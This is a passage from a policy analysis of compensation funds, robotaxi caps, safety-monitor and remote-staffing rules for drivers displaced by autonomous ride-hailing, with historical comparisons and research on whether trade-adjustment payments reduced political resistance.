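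None of this money would have gone to drivers as cash. Tuition for the Trade Adjustment Assistance training that Hyman studied cost about $10,000 a year, so $750,000 would pay for 75 places a year, and the November bill's $187,500 for fewer than 19. The Institute for Progress and Pombo both objected to spending the money on training. The Institute wanted the city to give drivers cash instead, while Pombo would have given the drivers' half to public transport or returned it to passengers through lower fares.

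An average of $938 makes the tax look trivial, but that is largely because it treats all four drivers alike. A full-time driver who covers 20 miles an hour drives about 40,000 miles a year, so a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles does the work of only 1.25 such drivers. For Uber's figure to be right, most of the four must drive part-time. If the fund paid in proportion to past miles, a full-time driver would receive a much larger amount:

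50,000 × $0.15 × ½ ÷ 1.25 = $3,000 a year

The low-wage workers in Rose and Shem-Tov's study lost a little over $40,000 in six years, or about $6,700 a year. The drivers' half of the tax would cover about 45 percent of a loss that size, and the whole tax would cover about 90 percent. The loss comes to about 17 cents for each mile the driver would have driven, slightly more than the 15-cent charge in the May bill.

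That comparison is probably too favourable because it ignores running costs. It may also be too harsh, because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and those miles raise money without displacing a driver. Even so, a levy of around 15 cents could pay for serious compensation if most of the money went to people who had driven full time. The November version could not have done so, because it would have provided a full-time driver with about $750 a year for three years, less than 6 percent of the loss.

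Drivers' losses are also heaviest early on, whereas the tax brings in the same amount each year. A city could follow New South Wales by paying drivers when their trips disappeared and recovering the cost from later years' tax. This would be risky if only one or two companies operated there, because they could leave and the city would lose the income it had counted on.

### The companies' objections

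Robotaxi companies and their supporters objected to the tax mainly because it fell on the safer car. The Innovation Majority, the think tank where Rogers works, calculated that an average driver pays about 1.4 cents a mile in D.C. petrol tax, a tenth of the proposed rate. States that have tested mileage charges on human drivers have proposed 1 to 3 cents a mile.

The petrol tax was not meant to compensate anyone for a lost job, so the tenfold difference does not show that 15 cents is too much. The worry about safety is better founded. Robotaxis could avoid about 40 cents in crash costs per mile. Suppose companies drove 90 miles instead of 100 because of the tax, and people took the other ten with human drivers. The city would collect $13.50, but crash costs would rise by $4, or about 30 cents for every dollar raised. That is a considerable cost, though it would be smaller if professional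 drivers are safer than average.

In Washington, the tax might not have reduced driving much, because the bill also limited the number of cars. A company that can run only 200 cars has good reason to keep them busy as long as each mile brings in more than it costs. The limit would also make it harder to pass the tax on to passengers. With too few cars to meet demand, the company would already be charging as much as riders would pay, so the tax would come mostly out of its profit.

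The Innovation Majority warned that the company could still decide not to come. It calculated that on a five-mile ride costing $15, the city's existing 6 percent tax on ride-hailing revenue would take 90 cents and the mileage tax 75 cents, or $1.65 in total. That excludes the drive to the passenger. If a third of the car's miles were empty, the mileage tax would be about $1.13 and the total just over $2. The law firm Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* found it unclear whether the mileage tax would replace the 6 percent tax or be added to it.

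The 90-cent charge already applies to human-driven rides, so the extra burden is the mileage tax, about 5 to 8 percent of the fare. But fares may not stay at $3 a mile. In figures the Star-Telegram published, Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, estimated that robotaxis probably need to charge close to $1 a mile to make a profit at scale. At that price, the 15-cent mileage tax would be at least 15 percent of the fare. A tax set as a share of the fare would adjust automatically, but it would collect nothing from empty cars.

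The permit fees were a bigger burden at first than the tax.

$6 million ÷ (200 × 50,000 × 3) = $0.20 a mile

A company with 200 cars would therefore have paid about 35 cents a mile during its first permit, nearly as much as the estimated safety gain. A company with 50 cars would have paid 95 cents. Sidley notes that the equivalent permit applications for a human-driven service cost $5,500. Large fixed fees favour the biggest companies, so the November bill was right to move towards a charge per vehicle. But the new charge replaced only a small fraction of the income from the fixed fees. A higher charge per car could have kept the early income without shutting out small firms.

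Business and community groups asked for a charge per trip instead of per mile, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). A charge per mile gives companies a reason to cut empty driving, which was one of Allen's aims. It also raises the cost of sending cars to outlying neighbourhoods, though the bill required companies to serve all parts of the city. If the charge reduced empty miles, it would raise less money for drivers, whose need for it doesn't depend on how efficiently the cars move. A charge per trip avoids that conflict but falls more heavily on short rides.

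The Institute for Progress wanted the same mileage tax on human-driven app rides. This would remove the penalty on safer cars and could raise the same sum at a much lower rate. If robotaxis drove 10 million miles a year in a city and human ride-hailing drivers drove 100 million, a charge of 1.4 cents on every mile would raise about $1.5 million, as much as 15 cents on robotaxi miles alone. It would also bring in money before robotaxis became common. But working drivers would help pay for their own compensation. A driver who earned $1 a mile and could not raise fares would lose 15 percent of her pay at the full 15 cents and 1.4 percent at the lower rate, so a broad charge is reasonable only if the rate is low.

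The Innovation Majority also argued that the tax addressed a problem that might never arise, because 200 cars would be a "rounding error" among thousands of drivers. Fischer and Reinstein put the District's gig workforce at about 35,000. By Uber's estimate, 200 cars would displace about 2 percent of those workers, so the objection is fair for one small fleet. But the November bill allowed 800 cars across the city, which would displace about 9 percent. Waiting until the losses were obvious would also mean starting the fund when it already needed to pay out.

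### Atlanta's proposal and Waymo's offer

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union has proposed a charge of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*. The money would go into a "driver transition fund" for training, grants and other help for displaced workers.

The Atlanta and Washington plans charge about the same. If a five-mile ride involves seven and a half miles of driving, Atlanta's charge of 50 cents to $1 a ride is about 7 to 13 cents a mile. But drivers would receive far more of each dollar in Atlanta than in Washington, because the Atlanta fund would be only for them. Waymo had driven 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by the end of March 2026. On the same assumptions, that is about 720,000 rides, which would have raised between $360,000 and $720,000.

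The union has no overall figures for its members' losses. It relies on accounts and screenshots of earnings that members share in a chat group, and it accepts that higher petrol and insurance costs may explain part of the losses. Gridwise reports that drivers' hourly pay in Austin fell 5.3 percent over a year in which robotaxis expanded, but Uber's chief executive says drivers on its app in Austin and Atlanta are earning more. The city may lack the power to act on some of the union's demands, because Georgia law broadly permits driverless cars.

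Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. A charge of 15 cents a mile would have raised about $41 million from the 271.3 million driverless miles the company had covered by June 2026. If each of its 3,000 cars displaced four drivers, the fund would come to about $1,700 per driver, paid once. Because the money would be available now, it would help the first drivers to lose work, which a levy does badly. But the fund is a fixed sum, like the dockworkers' fund of 1960, so it would not grow as Waymo added cars.

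## Slowing the rollout and keeping people in the system

The Washington tax and Waymo's offer would both give drivers money after robotaxis had begun taking their trips. A city can also slow the loss of trips by capping the number of robotaxis, or require companies to keep some people at work. Drivers then earn for longer, and some retire or change jobs before robotaxis affect them. But the companies grow more slowly or need extra staff, and crashes that robotaxis would have prevented still happen.

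### How many cars attrition can absorb

Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers, a tenth of them stop driving each year, and nobody replaces them. After three years, the number still driving would be:

10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7,290

The other 2,710 would have left by choice. If each robotaxi displaces four drivers, as Uber estimates, the city could admit about 680 robotaxis over those three years without forcing any drivers out.

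Robotaxi fleets have been growing much faster than that. Waymo's fleet grew from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*), nearly tripling each year. The table shows what would happen if the example city had 200 cars after one year and its fleet then grew at Waymo's rate.

| End of year | Robotaxis | Drivers displaced | Departures if 10% leave each year | Departures if 20% leave each year |
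|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 570 | 2,280 | 1,900 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 1,620 | 6,480 | 2,710 | 4,880 |

Attrition keeps up with the rollout for one year at the lower exit rate and two years at the higher. Growth in a single city could be slower because Waymo has spread its new cars over more places.

The calculation also assumes that nobody new starts driving. Ride-hailing drivers come and go quickly, so freezing sign-ups would shrink the workforce fast. But the people who leave soonest probably drive few hours, so they free little work for others when they go. A full-time driver of 55 is likely to stay much longer, so a city should measure attrition in hours of driving rather than people.

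### Drivers' pay where robotaxis operate

Uber argues that drivers do better when robotaxis take bookings through the same app as human drivers, an arrangement it calls a hybrid network. As evidence, it reports that hourly earnings fell and drivers spent less of their time carrying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo has its own app. It says earnings held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis shared the Uber app.

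Uber has not published the figures behind this comparison, and Gridwise's data show hourly pay falling in Austin. Phoenix is also a poor example of a shared app, because Waymo has long taken bookings there through its own app. Waymo's partnership with Uber in the city ended in May 2026, according to the newsletter Ride AI.

The number of robotaxi trips may explain the difference between the cities better than the choice of app, because a driver who loses a passenger to a robotaxi loses the same fare whichever app sent the car. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026).

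Steady hourly pay can also hide a large loss. Suppose human drivers in a city work 10,000 hours a day and complete 20,000 trips at $10 each, earning $20 an hour. Robotaxis then take 3,000 of those trips.

| | Hours worked | Trips | Hourly pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before robotaxis | 10,000 | 20,000 | $20 | $200,000 |
| Everyone keeps driving | 10,000 | 17,000 | $17 | $170,000 |
| Some drivers leave or cut their hours | 8,500 | 17,000 | $20 | $170,000 |

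Drivers as a group lose 15 percent of their income either way. A proper study would follow individual drivers' total income, including income from other jobs, and compare it with that of drivers in similar cities without robotaxis. No such study has appeared so far.

### Caps on the number of cars

The revised Washington bill would have limited each company to 200 robotaxis and the whole city to 800. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs keep a third or more of a fleet off the road at any time, so at most about 530 would have been on the road at once. The May version would have let the transport department raise a company's limit after approving its expansion plans. The November version removed that power, so any increase would have needed a new law.

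The citywide cap was probably tighter than it had to be to protect drivers. Uber estimated that 800 cars would displace 3,200 drivers. If 5 percent of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers left each year without being replaced, about 3,400 would be gone in two years. That workforce may include couriers, whose departure would not free up passenger trips, so the true margin may be smaller.

A fixed number will be wrong sooner or later, because nobody knows in advance how quickly drivers will leave. A city could instead raise the cap each year according to how much driving work had become free:

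new robotaxis allowed = hours given up by departing drivers ÷ hours of driving each robotaxi replaces

The apps' trip records would supply the first figure. The rule would need a limit on new drivers, or the hours they work would offset the hours lost when other drivers leave.

Caps also tend to create an interest group that wants to keep them. Four companies with 200 cars each would have filled Washington's quota, and a fifth could not have entered. Caps on taxi licences made them expensive, and some governments later compensated owners when the licences lost value. A city can reduce the problem by issuing short-term permits that holders cannot sell.

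Along with its caps, the revised bill would have given ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who repair robotaxis or their charging equipment, the right to organize and bargain collectively. Drivers could have negotiated with Uber over pay, or over which trips its app sends to human drivers and which to robotaxis. They would have had little to negotiate with Waymo, which does not use their labour. Their bargaining power would have been greatest at the start, when a few hundred robotaxis could not have replaced thousands of striking drivers.

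None of this became law. Prince Of Petworth's *JLG* (2026) quotes Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, who wrote in October that it was irresponsible to rush to legalize the cars while AI was expected to displace workers. The bill's defeat the next month gave drivers more time but left them without the organizing rights or the fund. If a later council allows the cars on easier terms, drivers will have no more protection than they had before.

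### Reserving rides for human drivers

In New Jersey, Uber went beyond recommending hybrid networks. One of its lobbyists circulated a draft that would require human drivers for at least 85 percent of rides, for three years, on any platform that offered driverless service. WIRED obtained the documents, and eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) notes that the draft is not part of the pending bill.

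Uber's paper describes hybrid networks as drivers and driverless cars working side by side on one network, and the New Jersey draft counts rides with a human driver, so the robotaxis would still arrive empty. Sheera (2026), in *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, wrongly writes that hybrid networks would require people to sit in the robotaxis.

The draft would affect the two companies differently because it applies to each platform rather than to the whole market. Waymo's own app has no human drivers, so Waymo would have to recruit thousands of them or offer its cars through a company that already had them. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that robotaxis make up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trips. Uber could increase that share thirtyfold before reaching the 15 percent limit.

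The rule might therefore save few jobs in its three years. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to provide about 8 percent of American ride-hailing by 2030, and a limit on the whole market would have no effect while their share stayed below 15 percent. It could have an effect in a city with a large robotaxi fleet. But the draft only guaranteed human drivers a share of rides. It did not set minimum pay or limit how many drivers could compete for those rides.

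Uber stands to gain a lot from such a law. It gave up developing its own driverless cars in 2020 and now depends on other companies' vehicles. If passengers book directly with Waymo, Uber earns nothing from the ride. The Next Web quotes Rogers calling the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to serve itself. Waymo says it doesn't object to hybrid networks, only to laws that require one business model, and that it already operates alongside human-driven apps in several cities without such a law.

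Uber itself also began offering fully driverless Motional cars in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). It may invest up to $10 billion in the technology, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." The service workers' union 32BJ SEIU has welcomed Uber's help in delaying robotaxis, but its president, Manny Pastreich, says he isn't depending on it.

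Uber has a selfish motive for favoring a hybrid network of robotaxis and human drivers, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Its best point is about busy periods. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars in the evening rush and 400 at other times. A company that uses only robotaxis must own 1,000, and 600 of them will stand idle outside the rush. A hybrid network could own 400 robotaxis and call on 600 human drivers for the rush, so the city would have fewer robotaxis.

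The drivers in this example would have only a few hours' work each evening. That suits a student or someone with a day job, but a full-time driver would lose the daytime trips that make up most of her income. Hybrid networks therefore help full-time drivers least, unless the law also reserves daytime rides for them.

Cities that raise pay for Uber drivers may also give companies more reason to replace them. Some places, for example, add the cost of drivers' benefits to fares. The more a human-driven ride costs, the more a company saves by automating it, so robotaxi companies may go first to the cities that protect drivers best. Applying the same charge to robotaxi rides would remove that incentive.

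### A person in every car

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage. The rule was due to start in October 2027.

The Minneapolis City Council passed regulations on autonomous ride-hailing, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them, calling them a back-door ban. Waymo, which was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel, also called the plan a de facto ban. Supporters argued that the rules would protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs. On 15 October they got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), and they said they would try again.

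A monitor paid $16 an hour, which is close to the city's minimum wage, costs 80 cents a mile when the vehicle averages 20 miles an hour. That would cancel most of the roughly $1 a mile that an operator saves on driver pay, and the company would still have to pay for the sensors and computers. Few companies would operate in the city on those terms. If they stayed away, the existing drivers would keep their trips and nobody would work as a monitor.

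Supporters also defended the monitors as a safety measure. A person in the car could move it out of an ambulance's way, which robotaxis do poorly on their own. Monitors are less suited to preventing crashes, because people are bad at watching a machine that they rarely have to correct. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator assigned to watch the road was looking at a phone. Waymo also achieved its low injury rate without anyone at the wheel.

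California's legislature has twice passed similar rules for heavy trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* describes the first, which the Teamsters union backed and Newsom called unnecessary. CARB's *2024* (2024), a summary by the state's air regulator, explains that the second bill, in 2024, would also have ordered a report on how driverless trucks affected safety and employment. The report could have been useful even without the rest of the bill, because there is so little independent evidence on drivers' losses.

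### Remote staff

Robotaxis already depend on some human labour. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a worker in an office, who can suggest a route or identify an obstacle. Waymo has about 70 of these workers on duty at a time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In 2026, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored a California bill, SB 1246, that would have required far more of them.

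The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes the April version of the bill, which required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. By June the requirement was one for every five. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. If two thirds of a 1,000-car fleet is on the road at any time and only those cars count, the April version would have required about 930 workers and the June version about 560.

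| Staffing | People on duty | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One for every three cars on the road | 222 | 930 |
| One for every five cars on the road | 133 | 560 |
| Waymo's current level | 23 | 100 |

If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet does the work of about 1,250 full-time drivers. At the April ratio, new jobs would have replaced about three quarters of those driving jobs, and at the June ratio a little under half, though not necessarily for the same people or in the same city.

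The union's public argument was about safety. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company was on hold for 53 minutes. More staff would probably have helped that night.

The research the Assembly committee cited gives less support to a fixed ratio. Bogg and Birrell found that a person supervising automated vehicles did best with five and could cope with as many as nine for short periods. With three, supervisors tended to interfere because they mistook normal driving for a problem. The April ratio would have matched this least effective workload. But supervisors in the experiment watched vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's staff respond when a car sends a request for help. The number of staff needed depends on how often requests arrive and, above all, on how many arrive at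 once.

By July the bill no longer included the ratio, but it still required any outside firm that sent technicians to stranded cars to employ at least 50 technicians. In *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance wrote that this minimum seemed arbitrary as a safety measure, since a small local towing firm might arrive sooner, but that it could encourage employment.

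The final law, which takes effect in July 2028, instead requires companies to have enough capacity for the most remote sessions they may have to handle at once, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Companies must also send local technicians to crashes immediately. The capacity requirement addresses the failure in San Francisco more directly than a ratio would, but it protects fewer jobs because it lets staffing fall as the cars improve. Remote drivers must be in the United States, but Waymo, which uses some staff in the Philippines, says its remote workers never drive the cars. The location rule may therefore move few of those jobs to the United States.

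### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways fought over a similar question for 35 years. Diesel locomotives did not need the firemen who had tended the boilers on steam locomotives, but in 1937 the railways agreed to carry firemen on most of their larger diesels. By 1959 they wanted to end the practice on freight trains and in rail yards.

Both sides made safety arguments. The union said the fireman watched the side of the track the engineer couldn't see, checked the engines and could take over if the engineer fell ill. The railways said that a brakeman, who usually rode in the cab of a freight train, could keep the same lookout, and that the fireman therefore added nothing.

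Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike. In November, the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The local unions could choose which 10 percent to keep. Each man's treatment depended mainly on his length of service.

| Years of service | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Under 2 | Dismissal with severance pay |
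| 2 to 10 | Kept on until offered a comparable railway job; severance if he refused it |
| 10 or more | Right to remain a fireman until he retired, won promotion or left |

The award expired in 1966 and the dispute resumed. In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas laws that required larger crews, because the evidence on safety conflicted and it was up to the legislature to weigh it. The two sides settled in 1972. Working firemen kept their jobs, the railways let the number of positions shrink through attrition, and the job became mainly a way to train new engineers.

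The sliding scale of protection would suit drivers because it gives the most to those who have built their lives around the work. The rest of the arrangement is harder to copy. Firemen could be promoted to engineer on the same railway, but drivers have no such promotion available. The railways also spent decades paying men whose work they considered useless. A similar safety dispute over robotaxis should be easier to settle, since crash rates with and without a driver are now available.

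### Driverless trains on Paris Métro Line 1

RATP, which operates the Paris Métro, automated Line 1, the network's oldest line and one of its busiest, without laying off the drivers. It ordered the system in 2005, introduced driverless trains in November 2011 and ran them alongside driver-operated ones until it withdrew the last of those in December 2012.

RATP moved the line's drivers, a little over 200 people, to other lines or into supervisory jobs. It had to place about 30 people a year over the seven years from order to completion, less than 2 percent of the network's more than 2,000 drivers. Ordinary retirements could create that many openings. The drivers also kept the same employer, so they avoided the loss of job security that hurt German miners so much.

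Safety was only part of the reason for the project, which also allowed more frequent and reliable trains. RATP installed doors along the platforms to keep people from falling onto the track. These doors don't depend on automation, since some stations on Line 13 have them and people still drive the trains there.

A bus company or a large taxi firm that automated one route or district at a time could treat its employees as RATP did. Waymo has no other lines where it could place the drivers it displaces, and most of those drivers never worked for it. A city would have to arrange the transfers itself, for example by giving displaced drivers priority for jobs on its buses.

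### What the delay costs

To estimate how many crashes a slower rollout would allow, suppose Washington had admitted the 800 cars in the revised bill at a rate of 200 a year instead of all at once. It would have had 600 fewer robotaxis in the first year, 400 fewer in the second and 200 fewer in the third. At 50,000 miles per car:

(600 + 400 + 200) × 50,000 = 60 million miles delayed

Waymo's figures imply 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers.

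60 × 3.1 = 186 injury crashes

About 12 of those would involve a serious injury or a death. A separate Waymo study, which matched human drivers by time of day as well as place, found 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles. At that rate, the delay would result in about 170 more injury crashes. With the lower rates that Teoh and colleagues found for San Francisco, the estimate would be about 58. All three estimates are too high if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

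At 40 cents a mile, the extra harm costs $24 million. The 800 cars would do the work of about 1,000 full-time drivers, whose losses at $40,000 each would total $40 million. The slower schedule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 60 percent of those losses. If professional drivers cause half as much harm as the average motorist, the saving is 15 cents a mile, the cost of delay falls to $9 million, and the threshold drops to less than a quarter.

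A gradual rollout might pass the lower test, because Cederlöf found lasting losses only in mass layoffs, and some drivers would retire or change jobs during the three years. It would probably not pass the higher test. If it doesn't, the city would do better to admit the cars sooner and pay the drivers. Postponing the launch and then admitting every car at once is harder to justify under either test, because it spares only the drivers who leave during the delay.

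Delaying the rollout by a few months to fix how robotaxis respond to school buses and fire crews may prevent more harm than the cars would have prevented by driving during those months. A delay in one city also does less harm nationally while robotaxis are scarce, because a car that Washington or Minneapolis turns away can prevent crashes in another city. That will no longer be true once companies can build enough cars for every city that wants them.

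## Whether compensation reduced resistance

If a city admits robotaxis quickly and compensates the drivers they displace, the payments might also weaken opposition to the cars. Politicians have often hoped that compensation would have this effect. According to Leibenluft, John F. Kennedy's promise of aid for workers hurt by imports helped him win the American Federation of Labor's endorsement in 1960. In 1962, unions backed lower tariffs in return for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

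Researchers have since tested whether compensation makes people less hostile to the change that put them out of work. Most of these studies count votes or requests for tariffs by county, so they can show how a county reacted but not whether the people who lost their jobs accepted the change.

### Votes and tariff demands under TAA

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, compared more than 3,000 American counties, using TAA applications to measure how many local workers had lost jobs to foreign competition. For every 1 percent of a county's workforce that applied between 2001 and 2004, President George W. Bush's 2004 vote share was about 0.09 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Where 5 percent applied, it was a little under half a point lower. The loss was smaller where the Labor Department had certified a larger share of applicants.

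Margalit ruled out one alternative explanation, that officials had refused more petitions in Democratic counties. But certified and refused workers may still have differed in other ways. Some of the difference may also reflect refused workers' anger at being turned down rather than certified workers' satisfaction with the money. A city that announces a fund and then turns most drivers away could face more hostility than one that promised nothing.

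The result is weaker among individual voters. Researchers who linked layoffs at particular firms to surveys of the same people over several years found that exposure to trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but hardly changed their votes for president, even in 2016. In *Trump and trade*, however, Ritchie and You (2021) find that counties with more TAA approvals gave Donald Trump less support that year, in both the Republican primary and the general election. Leibenluft describes the effect as modest. It is also a correlation, and places where workers are good at winning approval may differ politically from other places.

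A more direct measure of resistance is whether people ask the government to stop the change. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, studied 25 years of requests for antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Counties where TAA petitions had succeeded made fewer requests, after accounting for how much imports had harmed them, but counties where petitions had failed did not. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which uses these duties heavily.

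The contrast between successful and failed petitions makes it more likely that compensation mattered. But the contrast could also arise because approval may have been easier to get where a factory had already shut, and a company has no reason to seek a tariff to protect a closed factory. The Cato Institute's *Walking Trade Adjusted Eggshells*, a critique from a think tank that favours free trade, points out that antidumping duties are only one form of protection. An industry that stops requesting them may be lobbying for another form.

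American shoemakers kept lobbying for limits on imports after their workers were offered compensation. In 1976 the US International Trade Commission found unanimously that imports had seriously injured the industry, and five of its six members recommended some form of protection. Kim and Pelc recount that President Gerald Ford refused and offered the workers Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) instead. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter negotiated restrictions on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea, so the workers' compensation had delayed protection by about a year.

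Compensation has more clearly won over legislators. Democrats in Congress insisted on a larger TAA programme before they would vote for the 2002 trade bill. Across eleven trade agreements, members of the House were slightly more likely to vote yes when their districts could expect more TAA money. Members near the political centre of the House were also more likely to back an agreement that phased in tariff cuts gradually for industries in their districts. But the Cato Institute cites research by the political scientist Stephanie Rickard showing that 70 percent of legislators who voted against freer trade also supported more spending on TAA.

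### Late payments and unwelcome news

The strongest causal evidence comes from delays in TAA decisions. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, used the same near-random assignment of investigators that Hyman used to study training, but focused on how slow each investigator was. By then the law allowed 40 days for a decision, but the average in 2009 was 153. A county could not influence whether it got a slow investigator, so the delays should not reflect other characteristics of the county.

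In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 days of extra delay raised Trump's 2016 vote share by roughly 3 percentage points relative to the Republican share in 2008 or 2012. The effect was similar whether the department eventually approved or refused the petitions. In surveys, about 72 days of extra delay raised disapproval of the president by 4.4 points among union members and had no clear effect on other respondents.

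Three points is a surprisingly large effect. In the mid-2000s TAA covered fewer than one in a thousand American workers a year, so in most counties the petitioners alone could not have moved the vote that far. Balcazar and Lee think that union members spread the news at meetings, at work and in group chats. That would explain why the effect was concentrated where unions were strong, but some caution is still warranted because the effect was so much larger than the group directly affected. Atlanta's drivers already compare earnings in a chat group, so they would quickly learn if a city was slow to pay.

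Even prompt compensation can lose a politician votes. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, studied TAA between 1990 and 2007 and found that it hurt incumbents in areas that imports had barely affected. They argue that people who had not thought of trade as a threat learn from the payments that the government expects it to eliminate jobs, and become alarmed.

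A city that sets up a robotaxi fund before many drivers have lost trips has time to save money, but every driver learns from the announcement that the city expects them to lose work. If the city waits until the losses are obvious, it avoids alarming drivers but risks the delays that angered union members. However, drivers probably know more about robotaxis than most people in the 1990s knew about imports, so they would learn less from the announcement.

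The amount of compensation may matter less than politicians assume. During the 2018 trade war, the Trump administration paid farmers for sales they lost when other countries retaliated against American tariffs. The payment formula depended on which crops a farmer grew, so some farmers received much less than they had lost and others much more. Jares and Malhotra, in *Policy Impact and Voter Mobilization*, followed more than 165,000 affected voters and found that better compensation made almost no difference to whether Republican farmers voted in that year's congressional elections. This result is about turnout, so it does not show whom the farmers voted for. At the county level, the subsidies won back some of the votes that Republicans lost because of the retaliation.

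If voters respond more to whether a payment exists than to its size, a government that wanted only to reduce opposition would make small payments to many people. Those payments would poorly compensate the minority of displaced workers who have very large losses.

### A closure plan that won votes

In Spain, an agreement to close mines won the governing party votes in the areas that depended on them. In 2018, six months before a general election, the Socialist government agreed to close 28 mines. Between the 2016 and 2019 elections, the party's vote share rose 1.8 percentage points more in 108 mining municipalities than in 416 others in the same three provinces.

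The two groups had followed parallel trends in earlier elections, and the Socialists gained more closer to the mines. This suggests that the agreement caused the difference, although another event that affected only mining towns could have contributed. Studies of job losses from trade usually find that voters punish the government, so even a small gain is notable.

Payments to individual miners do not seem to explain the gain, because it was no larger in towns where miners made up more of the population. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with about 20 percent in León and Teruel. The unions had helped to negotiate the agreement, and they held local meetings to explain it and endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. This evidence is only suggestive, since Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many ways besides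 union membership.

Participants in the talks said that promises of new industry had mattered as well as protection for the miners. They also credited the minister, Teresa Ribera, with being honest about the closing date. The unions and companies accepted the agreement even though they thought that date was too early, and a city may not be able to expect fuller support than that from drivers.

Conditions in Spain made agreement easier. European subsidy rules were already forcing uncompetitive mines to shut, so the realistic alternative to a deal was closure with less help. Drivers, by contrast, can still hope to keep robotaxis out altogether, as most of the Minneapolis council tried to do. The Spanish package was also generous for the number of people involved, providing €250 million over nine years when 1,677 workers stood to lose their jobs.

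€250,000,000 ÷ 1,677 = €149,000 per worker

Much of that money was for the towns, not the workers, but it is still far more per displaced worker than any city or company has offered drivers.

### What people say in surveys

Survey experiments let researchers change the offer and leave everything else the same. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) showed a representative sample of Americans different climate policies, and found more support for those that included retraining for fossil fuel workers. Most respondents had no coal job to lose, so the result shows that compensation reassures the wider public but is weak evidence about miners. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) found that people in coal regions of the United States and India preferred spending that helped the whole community to payments only for the workers affected.

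Money can even reduce acceptance. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, and just over half said yes. When the researchers asked again and added a yearly payment to each resident, support fell to about a quarter. Some residents had apparently been willing to accept the store as a public duty and saw the payment as a bribe. Drivers differ because they stand to lose their income, and few regard giving it up as a duty. The Swiss result is more relevant to how a company presents its offer. A fund that a robotaxi company announces in the middle of a permit dispute looks more like an attempt to buy permission than one that a city requires from every operator.

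Experiments about automation have mostly measured what people want the government to do when machines threaten jobs. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) told respondents about a factory that was about to lay people off and varied the reason. Respondents could choose no action, payments to the workers or limits on imports. Even when the reason was new technology, support for import limits rose and support for payments did not. People wanted larger payments only when the reason was bad management. In three experiments, Zhang (2019) convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but this did not change their views on welfare, trade or immigration.

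Neither experiment tested whether people would accept machines in exchange for compensation, which is the choice a city would offer its drivers. But the results suggest that people who fear losing their jobs don't automatically see payments as the solution.

### Burial insurance

By the 1970s, American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance" because it paid workers a little after they lost their jobs and did nothing to save those jobs. Leibenluft quotes a 1971 assessment that the programme had "failed to neutralize resistance to a liberal trade policy". The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, even opposed TAA for a time in the 1970s, during a wider fight over trade.

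Low payments were only part of the problem. Most union members still have jobs, so they gain more from preventing layoffs than from help afterwards. People who have lost their jobs often leave the union and are poorly placed to organize. Leibenluft adds that politicians could cite TAA as a reason not to consider trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses.

Attempts to protect jobs can win votes even when they fail. The American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the industries they covered, but the areas where those industries were concentrated became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Residents may have valued having a government on their side. Similarly, a mayor who promises to keep robotaxis out will often sound more loyal to drivers than one who promises them $3,000 a year from a compensation fund.

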